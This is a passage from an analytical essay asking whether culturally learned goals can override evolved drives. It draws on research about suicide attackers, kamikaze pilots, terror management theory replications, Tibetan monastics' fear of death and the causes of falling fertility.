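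Some recruits expect a reward after death, which was one of the three main motives in the statements Palestinian attackers left behind. One Islamist bomber mentioned paradise in both his public statement and a private letter to his family, in which he promised his relatives that they would all meet there. Qirko takes the similarity between the two documents as a sign that he meant it. If so, he believed he was losing less by dying than an outsider would think, and he was drawn partly by an ordinary longing to be with his family. But very few people who believe in paradise volunteer to die, and secular organisations carried out half of the suicide missions in the three decades before 2003.

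Attackers may also expect to help relatives who are still alive. Estimates of what Hezbollah and Palestinian organisations have paid to an attacker's family range from $300 to $15,000, and the family usually gains respect as well. Under Hamilton's rule, a few hundred dollars would hardly make up for the children a young man might have had. He might still die out of love for his mother, even though his death would do little to spread his genes.

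This explanation also fits conflicting accounts of who is willing to die. One researcher argues that wealthier, better educated people are more willing because they care more about securing their descendants' future. Others suggest that organisations can more easily persuade young, unmarried men with poor prospects, who have less to lose. If relatives could matter in both cases, the theory does little to predict who will volunteer. Chechen rebels and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, typically offered families no such rewards.

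Revenge is often a more convincing motive. Robert Brym and Bader Araj found that 82% of documented Palestinian suicide attacks during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, were reactions to particular Israeli actions, such as the killing of a close relative. The Tamil Tigers deliberately provoked the government into reprisals and then recruited from the victims' families. Revenge cannot bring back the dead, and Qirko has difficulty fitting it into inclusive fitness theory unless it protects other relatives from harm. But an attacker's desire to avenge a brother he loved can be explained without giving ideas any special power.

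Qirko focuses mainly on recruits who have no relatives in the organisation. He proposes that organisations get them to sacrifice themselves by imitating the signs of kinship, which he calls induced altruism. People cannot see genes, so they seem to recognise kin by clues such as growing up together, looking alike and using family terms for each other. These clues can mislead them, much as a bird can be misled into feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest. For example, unrelated children raised together on Israeli kibbutzim often feel little sexual interest in one another as adults, much like siblings.

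If Qirko is right, we should expect organisations that want members to die for a cause to prefer young recruits, separate them from their real families, keep them close together, make them look alike and have them call each other brother or sister. He had earlier found the same practices in institutions that demand lifelong celibacy.

The Tamil Tigers fit this description closely. Recruits typically left home before they were fifteen, often against their parents' wishes. They wore uniforms, addressed each other as older sister or younger brother, and pledged loyalty daily to a leader they called Elder Brother. In Iran in the 1980s, boys who volunteered for martyrdom left their families for training camps, wore red headbands and called themselves children of Ayatollah Khomeini.

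Other organisations don't fit Qirko's theory that organisations imitate kinship to encourage sacrifice. Chechen attackers had little formal training. After the first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, communities honoured martyrs so highly that organisers no longer thought lengthy indoctrination necessary. Qirko suggests that organisations imitate kinship mainly where real kinship and community support are missing. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can now explain both organisations that use these practices and those that don't. Some of the practices also have other explanations, since uniforms help commanders tell their men apart from the enemy and young recruits have fewer people depending on them.

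The theory also needs a better comparison. Qirko and Whitehouse both object to explanations based on ideology because millions of people hold the same beliefs as attackers and never attack anyone. The objection applies equally to comradeship. Every modern army puts young men in uniform, takes them away from home and calls them brothers, yet hardly any become suicide attackers. Comradeship and belief may each make such an act more likely without being nearly sufficient.

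### The kamikaze pilots

Many people regard Japan's kamikaze pilots as the clearest case of a culture that taught young men to want death. Qirko mentions their connection with Bushido, the samurai code. The navy began organised suicide attacks in October 1944, when it was losing the Philippines, and nearly 4,000 airmen died in them over the next ten months.

Lieutenant Yukio Seki, who led the first successful kamikaze mission, was 23 and had married a few months earlier. His remarks to a reporter suggest that he did not want to die. He said that Japan's future was bleak if it had to kill one of its best pilots, and that he was going for his wife's sake and not for the emperor.

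*Kamikaze Diaries* (2006), by the anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney, examines the private writings of student pilots whom the government had drafted out of university. Many had read widely in European philosophy and doubted the official reasons for the war. One, Ichizo Hayashi, who was close to his mother and often wrote to her, admitted that he could not honestly say his wish to die for the emperor came from his heart. A man who waited on the pilots the night before they flew remembered them gulping sake, singing military songs and cursing. Some broke light bulbs with their swords or smashed windows with chairs, and some cried aloud.

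Officers commonly asked for volunteers in front of the whole unit, after a speech about patriotism. A man who held back would have to watch his friends go in his place. One pilot decided not to volunteer but was listed anyway, because his commander had proudly reported that every man had come forward. Superiors also beat trainees routinely, so a sense of having joined a loving family does not explain why these men obeyed.

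The pilots wanted to live, so the evidence on their feelings supports the idea of override better than the usual legend does. The evidence on how they came to volunteer supports it much less, because shame, fear of punishment and concern for friends could account for most of the volunteering. Many pilots also expected to die soon whatever they did. If a man thought he had a 90% chance of dying on ordinary missions, he gave up only a 10% chance of survival by volunteering for certain death.

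Even so, each pilot controlled his own aircraft. Some turned back and reported engine trouble, and the army confined many of those who returned in a barracks in Fukuoka, out of public view. A pilot who dived at a ship had passed up chances to turn round or come down near an island. He may have acted out of conviction, but he may also have been thinking of his mother's pride, the friends who had died the week before or the reception he would get if he went home.

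Their last letters are not conclusive, because military censors read the post and a pilot knew that his family would treasure what he wrote and perhaps show it to others. The diaries are more reliable because fewer people were meant to see them, but they come mostly from thoughtful students. Younger pilots, who had gone straight from school into military training, left less evidence of doubt, perhaps because they had fewer doubts or less practice at writing them down.

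### Whether the attackers already wanted to die

The kamikaze diarists wanted to live, but some other attackers may not have. The criminologist Adam Lankford argued in *The Myth of Martyrdom* (2013) that many suicide terrorists were suicidal in the ordinary sense. In his view, they were depressed, traumatised or in a personal crisis, and martyrdom gave them a way to die that their communities would honour rather than condemn. Organisers and relatives have good reason to deny this, since they benefit more if the attacker is seen as a hero than as someone desperate.

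The best evidence for Lankford's view comes from the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari. He and his colleagues examined 15 Palestinians whom the Israelis had caught before they could complete a suicide attack, and compared them with 12 other imprisoned militants and 14 organisers of such attacks. They judged that six of the 15 had suicidal tendencies, but no one in the other two groups did. All three groups were in prison, so despair at being imprisoned is unlikely to explain the difference.

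In *Martyrdom's would-be myth buster* (2014), Atran rejected Lankford's argument. He had long argued that attackers are psychologically much like the people around them, and that loyalty to a small group and its sacred values can lead ordinary people to do terrible things. Qirko reports much research that supports this view. Attackers are no more likely than others in their population to be mentally ill, poor or badly educated, and recruiters usually screen volunteers carefully. A member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad said his organisation would turn a man away if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that he was suicidal.

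That last statement is weak evidence, because Lankford would expect an organiser to say it. Broad comparisons of education and income are also unlikely to reveal that someone privately wishes to die. But Merari's sample is very small and consists of people who failed or got caught, who may have been less determined than those who succeeded. Even if his figures apply more widely, most attackers are not suicidal, so Lankford's argument reduces the number of possible overrides but does not eliminate them.

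It also shows why outward behaviour is a poor guide to motive. Two men may carry identical bombs to the same checkpoint. If one has wanted to die for years, the cause gives him an occasion and a justification. If the other loves his life, the cause, or another motive it draws on, must be strong enough to override his desire to live.

### Preferences made by threats

In the cases so far, the threats worked on people who still knew what they wanted. The essayist Ben Hoffman argues in *preference inversion* that someone who learns that showing a desire is dangerous may come to disown it and sincerely endorse its opposite. His main examples are moralities that condemn sexual desire and those that train warriors to move towards danger. A rule against stealing can be justified by what everyone gains from it, but he doubts that anything could compensate an animal for giving up reproduction.

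Hoffman thinks such moralities persist because they help groups win wars. In many battles, the side whose nerve breaks first loses, so a group benefits from soldiers who seek an honourable death and are hard to frighten off. Only some people can live this way, since a society in which everyone was chaste or eager to die would have no next generation. Warriors and clerics therefore depend on peasants, whose way of life ranks low in their own code.

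Hoffman's evidence from other apes does not support the central claim. He cites a report of male chimpanzees that were courting females when a dominant male appeared. Each hid his erection with his hand and so avoided a fight. They concealed a desire, but nothing suggests that they lost it or began to disapprove of it. Hoffman has a better example in people from conservative Christian backgrounds. Some of them, more often women in his experience, have trouble with sex even after they marry and their communities approve of it, so the effect has outlasted the prohibition. These are personal observations, however, and people who are afraid of sex may still want it.

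One critic objected that war is a poor example of inversion. Boys everywhere play at soldiers, and fighting has sometimes brought great reproductive success. The critic cited an estimate that 16 million men in central Asia descend from Genghis Khan. Young men may therefore have an inherited taste for combat that armies merely use. Hoffman replied that he meant cultures that teach soldiers to seek death. The critic agreed that a wish to die in battle resembles a vow of chastity much more than a love of fighting does.

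Another critic gave the example of a child who wants to eat only sweets. Adults press him to stop, and he feels coerced, but later he may agree with them. Social pressure can bring people closer to what they would want on reflection, and their first desire need not be their real one. Hoffman answered that moralising about sweets makes them more tempting, and that his own toddler, whom he tries not to lecture, often leaves them unfinished. One toddler is weak evidence, and the critic's point stands either way. Hoffman defines people's intrinsic preferences as those that remain once they have set aside influences that nearly anyone would reject on reflection, so he also needs reflection to decide which preferences count.

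This brings Hoffman's idea close to the test for an endorsed value. Suppose a student pilot convinces himself that he wants to die for the emperor because he cannot bear to think about what would happen if he refused. If he would stop approving of this goal once he realised why he held it, the goal may overcome his fear of dying without being a value he endorses. If he would still approve, the value is no less his because threats led him to it. Hoffman shows that sincerity is not enough to establish endorsement, but his examples cannot show how often coercion reverses a preference rather than only hiding it.

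### Cases that still look like override

Hunger strikers have to hold to a learned goal for longer than pilots do. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in the Maze prison near Belfast while demanding to be treated as political prisoners. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days and could have ended his fast at any time. Some families later authorised doctors to treat strikers who had lost consciousness, which suggests that love for relatives worked against the strike.

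But loyalty and honour could explain much of the strikers' extraordinary endurance. Each man after Sands knew that friends had already died for the same demands, and anyone who quit would have had to live with that. They also had an audience, since voters elected Sands to the British parliament during his fast. People who fast often report that hunger pangs fade after a few days, so the drive to eat may have been weaker than usual for most of the strike.

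A better candidate is Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer whom the Nazis beheaded in 1943 for refusing to fight for Hitler. He had a wife and three young daughters. He had no unit to be loyal to, many of his neighbours thought he was wrong, and his bishop advised him to put his family first. Comradeship and the desire for status therefore explain very little. But he was a devout Catholic who believed he would lose eternal life if he obeyed, so it is not clear that he had given up his interest in living.

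Religion played a smaller part at the Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad, where several scientists starved to death during the German siege while guarding a seed collection that included rice, peas and wheat. They wanted to save it for future plant breeders. Dmitri Ivanov, the rice specialist, died with thousands of packets of rice in his care. He certainly felt hunger, and the people who would benefit were mostly strangers, many of them not yet born. The example of colleagues making the same sacrifice may have influenced the scientists, as may the Soviet state's severe punishment of theft, although someone dying of hunger has little left to fear from punishment.

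Cases like these are rare. Most deaths for a cause involve comrades, relatives, an admiring public, a hoped-for paradise, a wish to die or an officer with the power to punish, and often several of these. Recruitment and coercion can therefore explain most of what soldiers and suicide attackers do, although they explain less about which cause people die for. The cases of Jägerstätter and the Leningrad scientists make it likely that a learned goal can sometimes prevail mainly by its own strength. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because nobody has found a case in which every other motive was absent.

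## Whether beliefs and values work by easing the fear of death

The scientists who starved beside a seed collection in Leningrad seem to have died for strangers. Terror management theory, from social psychology, suggests that they may also have been easing their own fear of death. The collection would outlast them, and people who feel part of something lasting may find death easier to face. If values generally work this way, the fear of death strengthens even the values that people die for. The cases that look most like values overriding an evolved drive would then be cases of values recruiting that drive.

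The idea comes from the anthropologist Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). Jong, Ross and colleagues explain in *The religious correlates of death anxiety* that Becker thought people evolved to fear death and saw culture as an attempt to deny that they will die. He thought religion did this best and that nationalism, art and science were substitutes for it.

In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's idea into a theory they could test. They reasoned that people want to stay alive, as other animals do, but also know that they will die, and that this knowledge could terrify them. In their theory, a culture holds off the terror by offering immortality, either literal, such as heaven or rebirth, or symbolic, such as a place in a nation that will outlive its members. To benefit, people have to believe in their culture's picture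 of the world and live up to its standards. Self-esteem, the feeling that they are doing so, therefore also protects them.

The theory requires people to dread ceasing to exist, but they need not inherit that dread directly, and Pope thinks they don't.

### Thinking about death in the laboratory

If values ease the fear of death, people who have just thought about death should defend their values more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about the emotions their own death arouses and what they think will happen to them as they die. Others write about dental pain or watching television. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone judges a person who upholds or offends their values. American participants, for example, might read an essay criticising the United States, supposedly written by an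 immigrant, and say how much they like the author.

Terror management researchers include the unrelated task to let time pass, because they think people at first push thoughts of death out of their minds. They think this becomes too tiring after two to six minutes, so the thoughts return and people turn to their values for protection.

In a 1989 study, Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own deaths set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The result became famous because judges are trained and experienced in making such decisions impartially. But with about 11 judges in each group, a few unusually severe ones could have raised the average substantially.

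By 2010, Burke, Martens and Faucher had combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and the outcome measured, which is a large effect for social psychology. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 65% of the people reminded of death would score above the overall median, compared with 35% of the rest.

Many Labs 4, a project that repeated one of the classic experiments in many laboratories, found almost no effect. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff led the project, in which 21 laboratories across the United States tested more than 2,200 people. Participants wrote about death or television and then rated two essay writers, one pro-American and one anti-American. About half the laboratories followed a procedure drawn up with advice from the original researchers, and the rest designed their own. Neither set of laboratories reproduced the effect.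 Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, give the published estimate as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. On the same bell curve, 0.07 would put about 51% of those who wrote about death above the median, compared with 49% of those who wrote about television.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, objected to the team's analysis because, they argued, the preregistered plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the smaller samples, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data in 45 ways, varying which laboratories and participants they included, and found evidence against the effect in all but two. Even in those two, the data were less than twice as likely if the effect was real as if it was not.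 Chatard and colleagues' selections left between 225 and 699 people, which Hoogeveen and colleagues considered too few for a firm conclusion either way.

The timing may also have affected the results. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original researchers said beforehand that they would not run the study then. Participants may have reacted differently to an essay attacking America in those months. If so, the effect is much less general than a theory of all human culture implies.

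Treger and colleagues ran five studies to extend the theory, two of them using the bail question, and expected the basic effect to appear. It did not, and the average across their pooled results did not differ significantly from zero. Some participants were recruited online for small payments, such as 35 cents, and may not have thought hard about dying. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023), in *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, tested 895 Japanese adults for unconscious bias between Japanese and Korean surnames and also found no effect.

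Other researchers still think the effect is real. Roy Baumeister, who has argued against terror management theory for more than thirty years, says his laboratory has found the effect over a dozen times, although he disputes what it means.

### How so many experiments could have misled

Small experiments can produce large published effects even if the true effect is tiny. The average experiment of this kind had about 28 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference usually has to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, nearly every published difference will be at least that large, however small the true effect is. Averaging hundreds of these results will not remove the exaggeration.

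Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, looked for this problem in studies of a more specific claim, that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm is on their minds. For example, reminding them of fairness as well should make them fairer. The 64 published results showed an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. After correcting for selective publication and flexible analysis, the team got estimates from −0.36 to 0.15, depending on the method. The team included Burke, whose earlier review had found such a large effect.

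Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined the main claim using between 643 and 825 studies, and their methods gave conflicting answers. They concluded that some studies had detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual results may be spurious. They advised anyone repeating the experiments to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half of Burke's figure. If the true correlation is 0.18, an experiment with 28 people in each group would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

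Replication Index, a critic's blog, drew a harsher conclusion from the same data. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) argues that, after accounting for selective publication, nobody can rule out that all the significant results are false positives. Its best estimate of the maximum share of false positives was 43%, with a margin of error from 20% to 100%. The post makes an exception for 15 studies whose results are too strong to be chance, though mistakes or fraud could also explain them. The argument is only about what the data can rule out, so there could still be a small real effect.

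The largest recent test, reported by Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) in *Registered Replication Report*, examined an earlier step in the theory. It analysed data from 3,415 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries, who wrote about either death or dental pain and then completed word puzzles. A student with death in mind might complete "COFF _ _" as "coffin" rather than "coffee". Students who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, an average of 0.17 more out of a possible six.

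The students produced more death-related words immediately after writing than after a delay, the opposite of what the theory's account of suppressed thoughts predicts. Rife and colleagues suggest that people may think about death without defending their values more strongly, or that the writing task may be too weak to make them do so. They did not measure whether students defended their values. They collected the data during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when students writing about toothache may also have been thinking about death.

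### Comfort or allies

Some evolutionary psychologists found the theory implausible well before the failed replications. Carlos Navarrete, Daniel Fessler and Lee Kirkpatrick argued that fear is useful because it makes people act on danger. Someone who feels calmer about a lion because he belongs to a great tribe is more likely to be eaten, so selection should have removed any mechanism that calmed people this way. If dread had become strong enough to paralyse people, selection could have weakened it, which seems simpler than making people depend on an elaborate culture to soothe it.

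This argument is strong for fear of immediate dangers such as lions, but terror management theory is mostly about the dread of dying some day. Someone who lies awake with no danger nearby gains little from that dread. The theory could also be true even if selection built no special calming mechanism, since people may keep the beliefs that comfort them, much as Singh thinks they keep healing ceremonies that seem to work. The objection counts mainly against the idea that selection gave people culture to protect them from terror.

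The critics also offered another explanation of the experiments. People in danger have always needed allies, and one way to keep them is to show loyalty to what the group values. Threats other than death should therefore have the same effect if allies could help with them. In experiments in the United States and Costa Rica, Navarrete and his colleagues found that people also favoured their own group more after imagining a theft or being cut off from others. More recently, *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports that people conform more right after a reminder of a crisis and that conforming reduces their worry about death. The researchers count this in favour of terror management theory, but the explanations are hard to tell apart because people looking for allies would also conform.

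In both explanations, a learned value gets its strength from an older motive, either relief from dread or the need for allies. Researchers could distinguish them by asking people to imagine a death that no ally could prevent, such as sudden heart failure, and then to give their opinions anonymously. People should still defend their values if the motive is relief from dread, but much less if it is the need for allies, unless they show loyalty out of habit even when nobody is watching.

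If thinking about death has no effect, neither explanation is needed. Treger and colleagues had planned to compare thoughts of death with thoughts of losing all one's relationships or going through a break-up. Thinking about death made no difference, so they could not test whether the other threats worked as well.

### Monks who deny the self

Researchers can test more directly whether beliefs ease the fear of death by asking believers how afraid they are. Buddhist philosophers teach that nobody has a self that lasts from one moment to the next, and that people fear death because they imagine they have one. The philosopher Derek Parfit also thought that giving up belief in a lasting self should make death matter less.

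In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this with Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. The monastics professed the doctrine. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their connection to their future selves at an average of 6, compared with 79 for Americans. Every monastic chose 0 for the self five years ahead. When asked how they coped with the prospect of death, 95% of the monastics said they reminded themselves that no self stays the same.

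The researchers then gave a questionnaire about the fear of dying within a year to 1,585 people, including 300 monastics. On the questions about the destruction of the self, the monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7, while the other groups averaged 3.04 to 3.63. Senior Tibetan scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer, averaged 2.23. The monastics' extra fear was specific to losing the self. Across all the fears on the questionnaire, such as fear for one's family or of punishment after death, they scored about the same as most other groups.

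The monastics also seemed more attached to their own lives. Participants imagined having one dose of a medicine that would extend their life by six months, and said whether they would give it to a stranger who would gain more time from it. 72% of the monastics would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with 26% to 34% of the Hindus and Americans.

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics deny the self in argument but still feel that they have one. A monk who remembers his childhood feels that it happened to him, whatever he believes about persons. His training may better convince him that no self passes into the next life. Death would then threaten the only self he still feels he has, whereas a Hindu or a Christian expects an immortal soul to survive. Buddhist tradition distinguishes a philosophical belief in the self, which argument can remove,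 from an innate one, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators.

The study compares people at one time, so it cannot show that the teaching made anyone more afraid. People who already feared annihilation may have been more likely to enter a monastery. Monastics also spend much more time than most people thinking about the destruction of the self, and may have understood the questions differently. Still, almost all of them said they used the doctrine to cope with death, and they were far more afraid of losing the self than they should be according to the doctrine.

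### Religious belief and fear

Jong and colleagues found little relationship between religiosity and the fear of death in 202 results from 100 studies. In 106 of the results, there was no significant relationship. In 60, religious people were less afraid, and in 36 they were more afraid. The average correlation was −0.06, so religiosity accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in fear. Belief in an afterlife, which might be expected to ease the fear more, had the same average correlation.

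People's reasons for being religious mattered more. Those who treated their faith as an end in itself tended to be less afraid of death (a correlation of −0.21), and those who used it for other purposes, such as company or comfort, tended to be more afraid (0.27).

The average could also be near zero because the relationship is curved. If firm believers and firm atheists are both calm and people in between are afraid, the two halves of the curve may cancel out. Of the 11 studies that looked for this pattern, 10 found at least some support for it. Terror management theory predicts it, because atheism is also a worldview that people can hold with conviction. But the pattern could also arise because frightened people turn to religion and become calmer only once they believe, or because a little religion makes people afraid of judgement. Most of the studies included few non-religious people,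 and correlations alone cannot confirm any of these explanations.

### Losing a fear and acting against it

There is little evidence that culture can remove the fear of death. Committed believers may be somewhat calmer than others, but the monastics strongly feared losing the self even though they thoroughly denied it. This is roughly what one would expect if the fear depends on feelings and bodily reactions that do not change when people's opinions do.

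Terror management theorists can answer that a culture comforts its members all the time, so having people write about death for a few minutes, or comparing one believer with another, reveals little of the culture's effect. This may be true, but it leaves the theory without its main experimental support. For now there is no good reason to think that people's values get most of their strength from the fear of death, and the Leningrad scientists' devotion to their seeds remains a possible case of a culturally transmitted goal overriding evolved drives.

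People can act against the fear of death while still feeling it. The kamikaze diarists were plainly afraid, and many of them flew anyway. The monastics' answers about the medicine suggest that doctrine by itself may not enable people to act despite their fear, although the choice was imaginary and nobody had trained them for it.

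## Why people came to want small families

People lower their own fitness most often by having fewer children than they could feed and raise. Billions do this, whereas very few die for a cause. Small families became common as people grew richer, though a simple evolutionary model would predict that families would get larger.

Demographers usually measure childbearing by the total fertility rate. This is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and, at each age, had children at the average rate for women of that age in a given year. Where few people die young and nobody migrates, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population steady in the long run. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the global rate fell from around 5 in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. More than two-thirds of the world's people live in countries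 where the rate is below 2.1.

| Children per woman | 1994 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.93 | 2.25 |
| Nigeria | 6.32 | 4.38 |
| India | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| United States | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| Sweden | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| Poland | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| China | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| South Korea | 1.67 | 0.73 |

The figures for 2024 are projections, and some may be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN's figures do not yet reflect recent falls in fertility in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate that the world's fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20, slightly above the usual 2.1 because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. If they are right, global fertility is below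 replacement for the first time, though they accept that the difference is within measurement error.

The total fertility rate can also mislead when people change the timing of births. If all the women in a country had their first child two years later than planned, the rate would drop for a while even if none of them ended up with fewer children. South Korea's rate rose to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), but that is still far below replacement. A study cited by the research institute KIHASA attributed the smaller rise in 2024 to a growing number of women in their early thirties and perhaps to couples catching up on marriages and births postponed during the pandemic.

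Other animals tend to have more young when they have more food, and in most societies before industrialisation, richer men had more children. In industrial societies this link weakened or reversed. Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera (2022), in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, point out that the reversal may be partly an illusion. Studies that compare people at a single time generally suggest that richer people have fewer children, but most of the better studies that follow people over time suggest that those with higher incomes have more once a country's fertility has fallen. It is harder to explain why rich and poor alike have far fewer children than they could afford.

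### What the rival explanations predict

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, compares a dozen evolutionary hypotheses. Most of them are versions of three ideas.

The first explanation is that parents have fewer children to prepare each one better for adult life. A child in a foraging band needs food and some years of learning, but parents in a modern economy can spend almost any amount on education, and each additional child reduces what the others get. Some researchers think this strategy eventually produces more descendants, because well-placed children and grandchildren can afford larger families. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan disagrees. He argues that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families to get them, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. Now nearly all children survive and few people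 are too poor to have children, but people still strive for wealth and status.

Both versions predict that children from small families will be better educated and richer, but only the first predicts that small families will eventually have more descendants. That prediction is demanding. If a couple could have had five children but stop at two, each of the two must have two and a half times as many children as each of the five would have had, just to give the couple the same number of grandchildren.

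The second idea is that people's evolved desires are mismatched with modern conditions. People inherited desires for sex and status but no wish for any particular number of children, and contraception now lets them satisfy both desires without having many. Colleran says that many evolutionary psychologists hold this view but have done almost no theoretical work on it, so its predictions are rather loose. Its simplest form implies that fertility should fall when reliable contraception arrives and be low wherever people can easily get it.

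The third idea is that people learn to want small families by copying others, especially the educated and successful. If so, the number of children a woman has should depend on the people around her as well as on her own circumstances. Neighbouring regions that are equally rich could have different birth rates if their people speak different languages. Small families could also spread from a rich region to a poor one that shares its language. Colleran describes a mathematical model in which a preference for small families spreads despite strong natural selection for large ones, if people learn a good deal from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm.

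### Four generations in Sweden

Testing whether small families gain descendants in the long run requires records that cover several generations. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used such records for 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They knew the size and social class of each person's birth family, and they traced all registered descendants up to 2009.

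Children from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. If marks follow a bell curve, about 63% of the children from small families did better than the average child from a large one. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes as adults. The parents' class made a larger difference than the number of siblings, and having few siblings helped most in families that were already well off. One possible reason is that the state pays for every child's basic schooling, while parents pay for extra tuition.

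These advantages lasted for generations, though they faded. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

But people with small families did not end up with more descendants. Their grandchildren and great-grandchildren were no more likely to survive or marry, and did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person born at the hospital. They worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, and weighted this by kinship, as Hamilton did. Estimated fitness rose with the number of children and did not level off even for the largest families, yet these people had only 1.7 children on average.

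The results contradict the theory that small families maximise descendants in the long run, and they match what Kaplan's version predicts. The study has limits. Couples with large families may have differed from others, for example in health or religion, and passed the difference on to their children. Sweden also has a strong welfare state, so large families may do worse in countries where poor children get less help. Some theorists also suggest that rich families with few children would outlast the rest in a severe crisis, which Sweden did not have in those years, but researchers who modelled this found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small families leave more descendants.

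In Sweden, sons of well-off parents had more children than sons of poor parents, largely because fewer of them remained childless. Gaining status was therefore not itself bad for fitness, but having fewer children for the sake of status leaves a family with fewer descendants.

### Twenty-two communities in Poland

The Swedish study shows what parents gain by having few children, but not how they came to want few. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) looked for the influence of neighbours in a farming area of Poland. They interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town. The communities were close together and similar in religion, ethnicity and economic development, but women aged 45 and over averaged 3.0 children in one community and 4.8 in another.

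Educated women had fewer children, as they do in most places. A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had 13% fewer children. She also had 18% fewer if the community's average was one standard deviation higher, whatever her own education. The researchers allowed for differences in wealth, population density and how far people had moved from farming to paid work. With these held constant, they predicted that a woman would have 3.25 children in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

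The likely ranges for the two percentages overlap (roughly 8 to 19% for a woman's own education and 10 to 26% for the community's). The study is therefore evidence that neighbours' education matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than a woman's own.

The researchers also tried to distinguish copying from competition. If parents limit their families because their children will have to compete with well-educated rivals, educated women should respond most strongly to educated neighbours, since they have the most to gain from investing in each child. Instead, the difference between communities came from less educated women, who had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university. Less educated women in these communities also had better educated friends, and nearly half of the women's social contacts lived elsewhere.

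This fits the idea that women learn from the people they know, but nobody observed them doing it. An unmeasured difference, such as a good local school, could have raised the average level of education and also led every family to spend more on each child. Colleran acknowledges in her review that differences between communities can often be interpreted either way. The effect of education is ambiguous too, because education raises the earnings a woman would give up by staying at home and also introduces her to new people and ideas.

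In the Polish data, relatives made up the same share of women's contacts in better educated communities as elsewhere. This counts against the popular account that relatives encourage people to have children, so birth rates fall when people move away and spend more time with strangers. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, add that women in Tanzania and Thailand were more likely to use contraception if they had certain relatives around or wider family ties. They also note that nobody yet has direct causal evidence that people copy the small families of those they admire.

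The timing of births provides another test. Varas Enríquez and colleagues studied 6,802 women in Chile who were born in the 1960s and had their children while the country's birth rate was falling steeply. Better-off women started having children later, spaced them more closely, stopped earlier and had fewer. The researchers expected this pattern if women first build up an education and a career and then interrupt their careers as briefly as possible. They expected the best-off women to have long gaps between births if women were mainly copying high-status people who put off having children. That second expectation seems too strict, because a woman who copied a successful doctor's career might also copy the doctor's closely spaced births. The Chilean results therefore support the investment explanation but are only weak evidence against the cultural one.

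### Contraception, and why women stop using it

Fertility in Europe began to fall about two centuries before the pill went on sale, so good contraception does not seem to have caused the decline by separating sex from reproduction. Couples relied on older methods, such as withdrawal, which take some determination. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, people can get modern contraception and still have large families.

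People can also use contraception without wanting a small family. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use it often have more children than women who don't. Many use it to space their births, and in rural Gambia women use it to recover between pregnancies so that they can have more children later. Early users tend to be women who already have many children for their age.

Contraception can nevertheless speed up a decline in birth rates. In Chile, the birth rate fell steeply in the decades when the state promoted family planning and introduced modern contraceptives. Varas Enríquez and colleagues find these policies a simpler explanation for the speed of the decline than the theory that parents noticed more children surviving and so had fewer.

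Even where contraception is available, women don't always keep using it. Worldwide, about one in five women who have used a modern method stop while they still want to avoid or delay pregnancy. The most common reason is side effects or health worries, including the fear that hormones cause cancer or infertility. Women cite cost, availability and a partner's wishes much less often.

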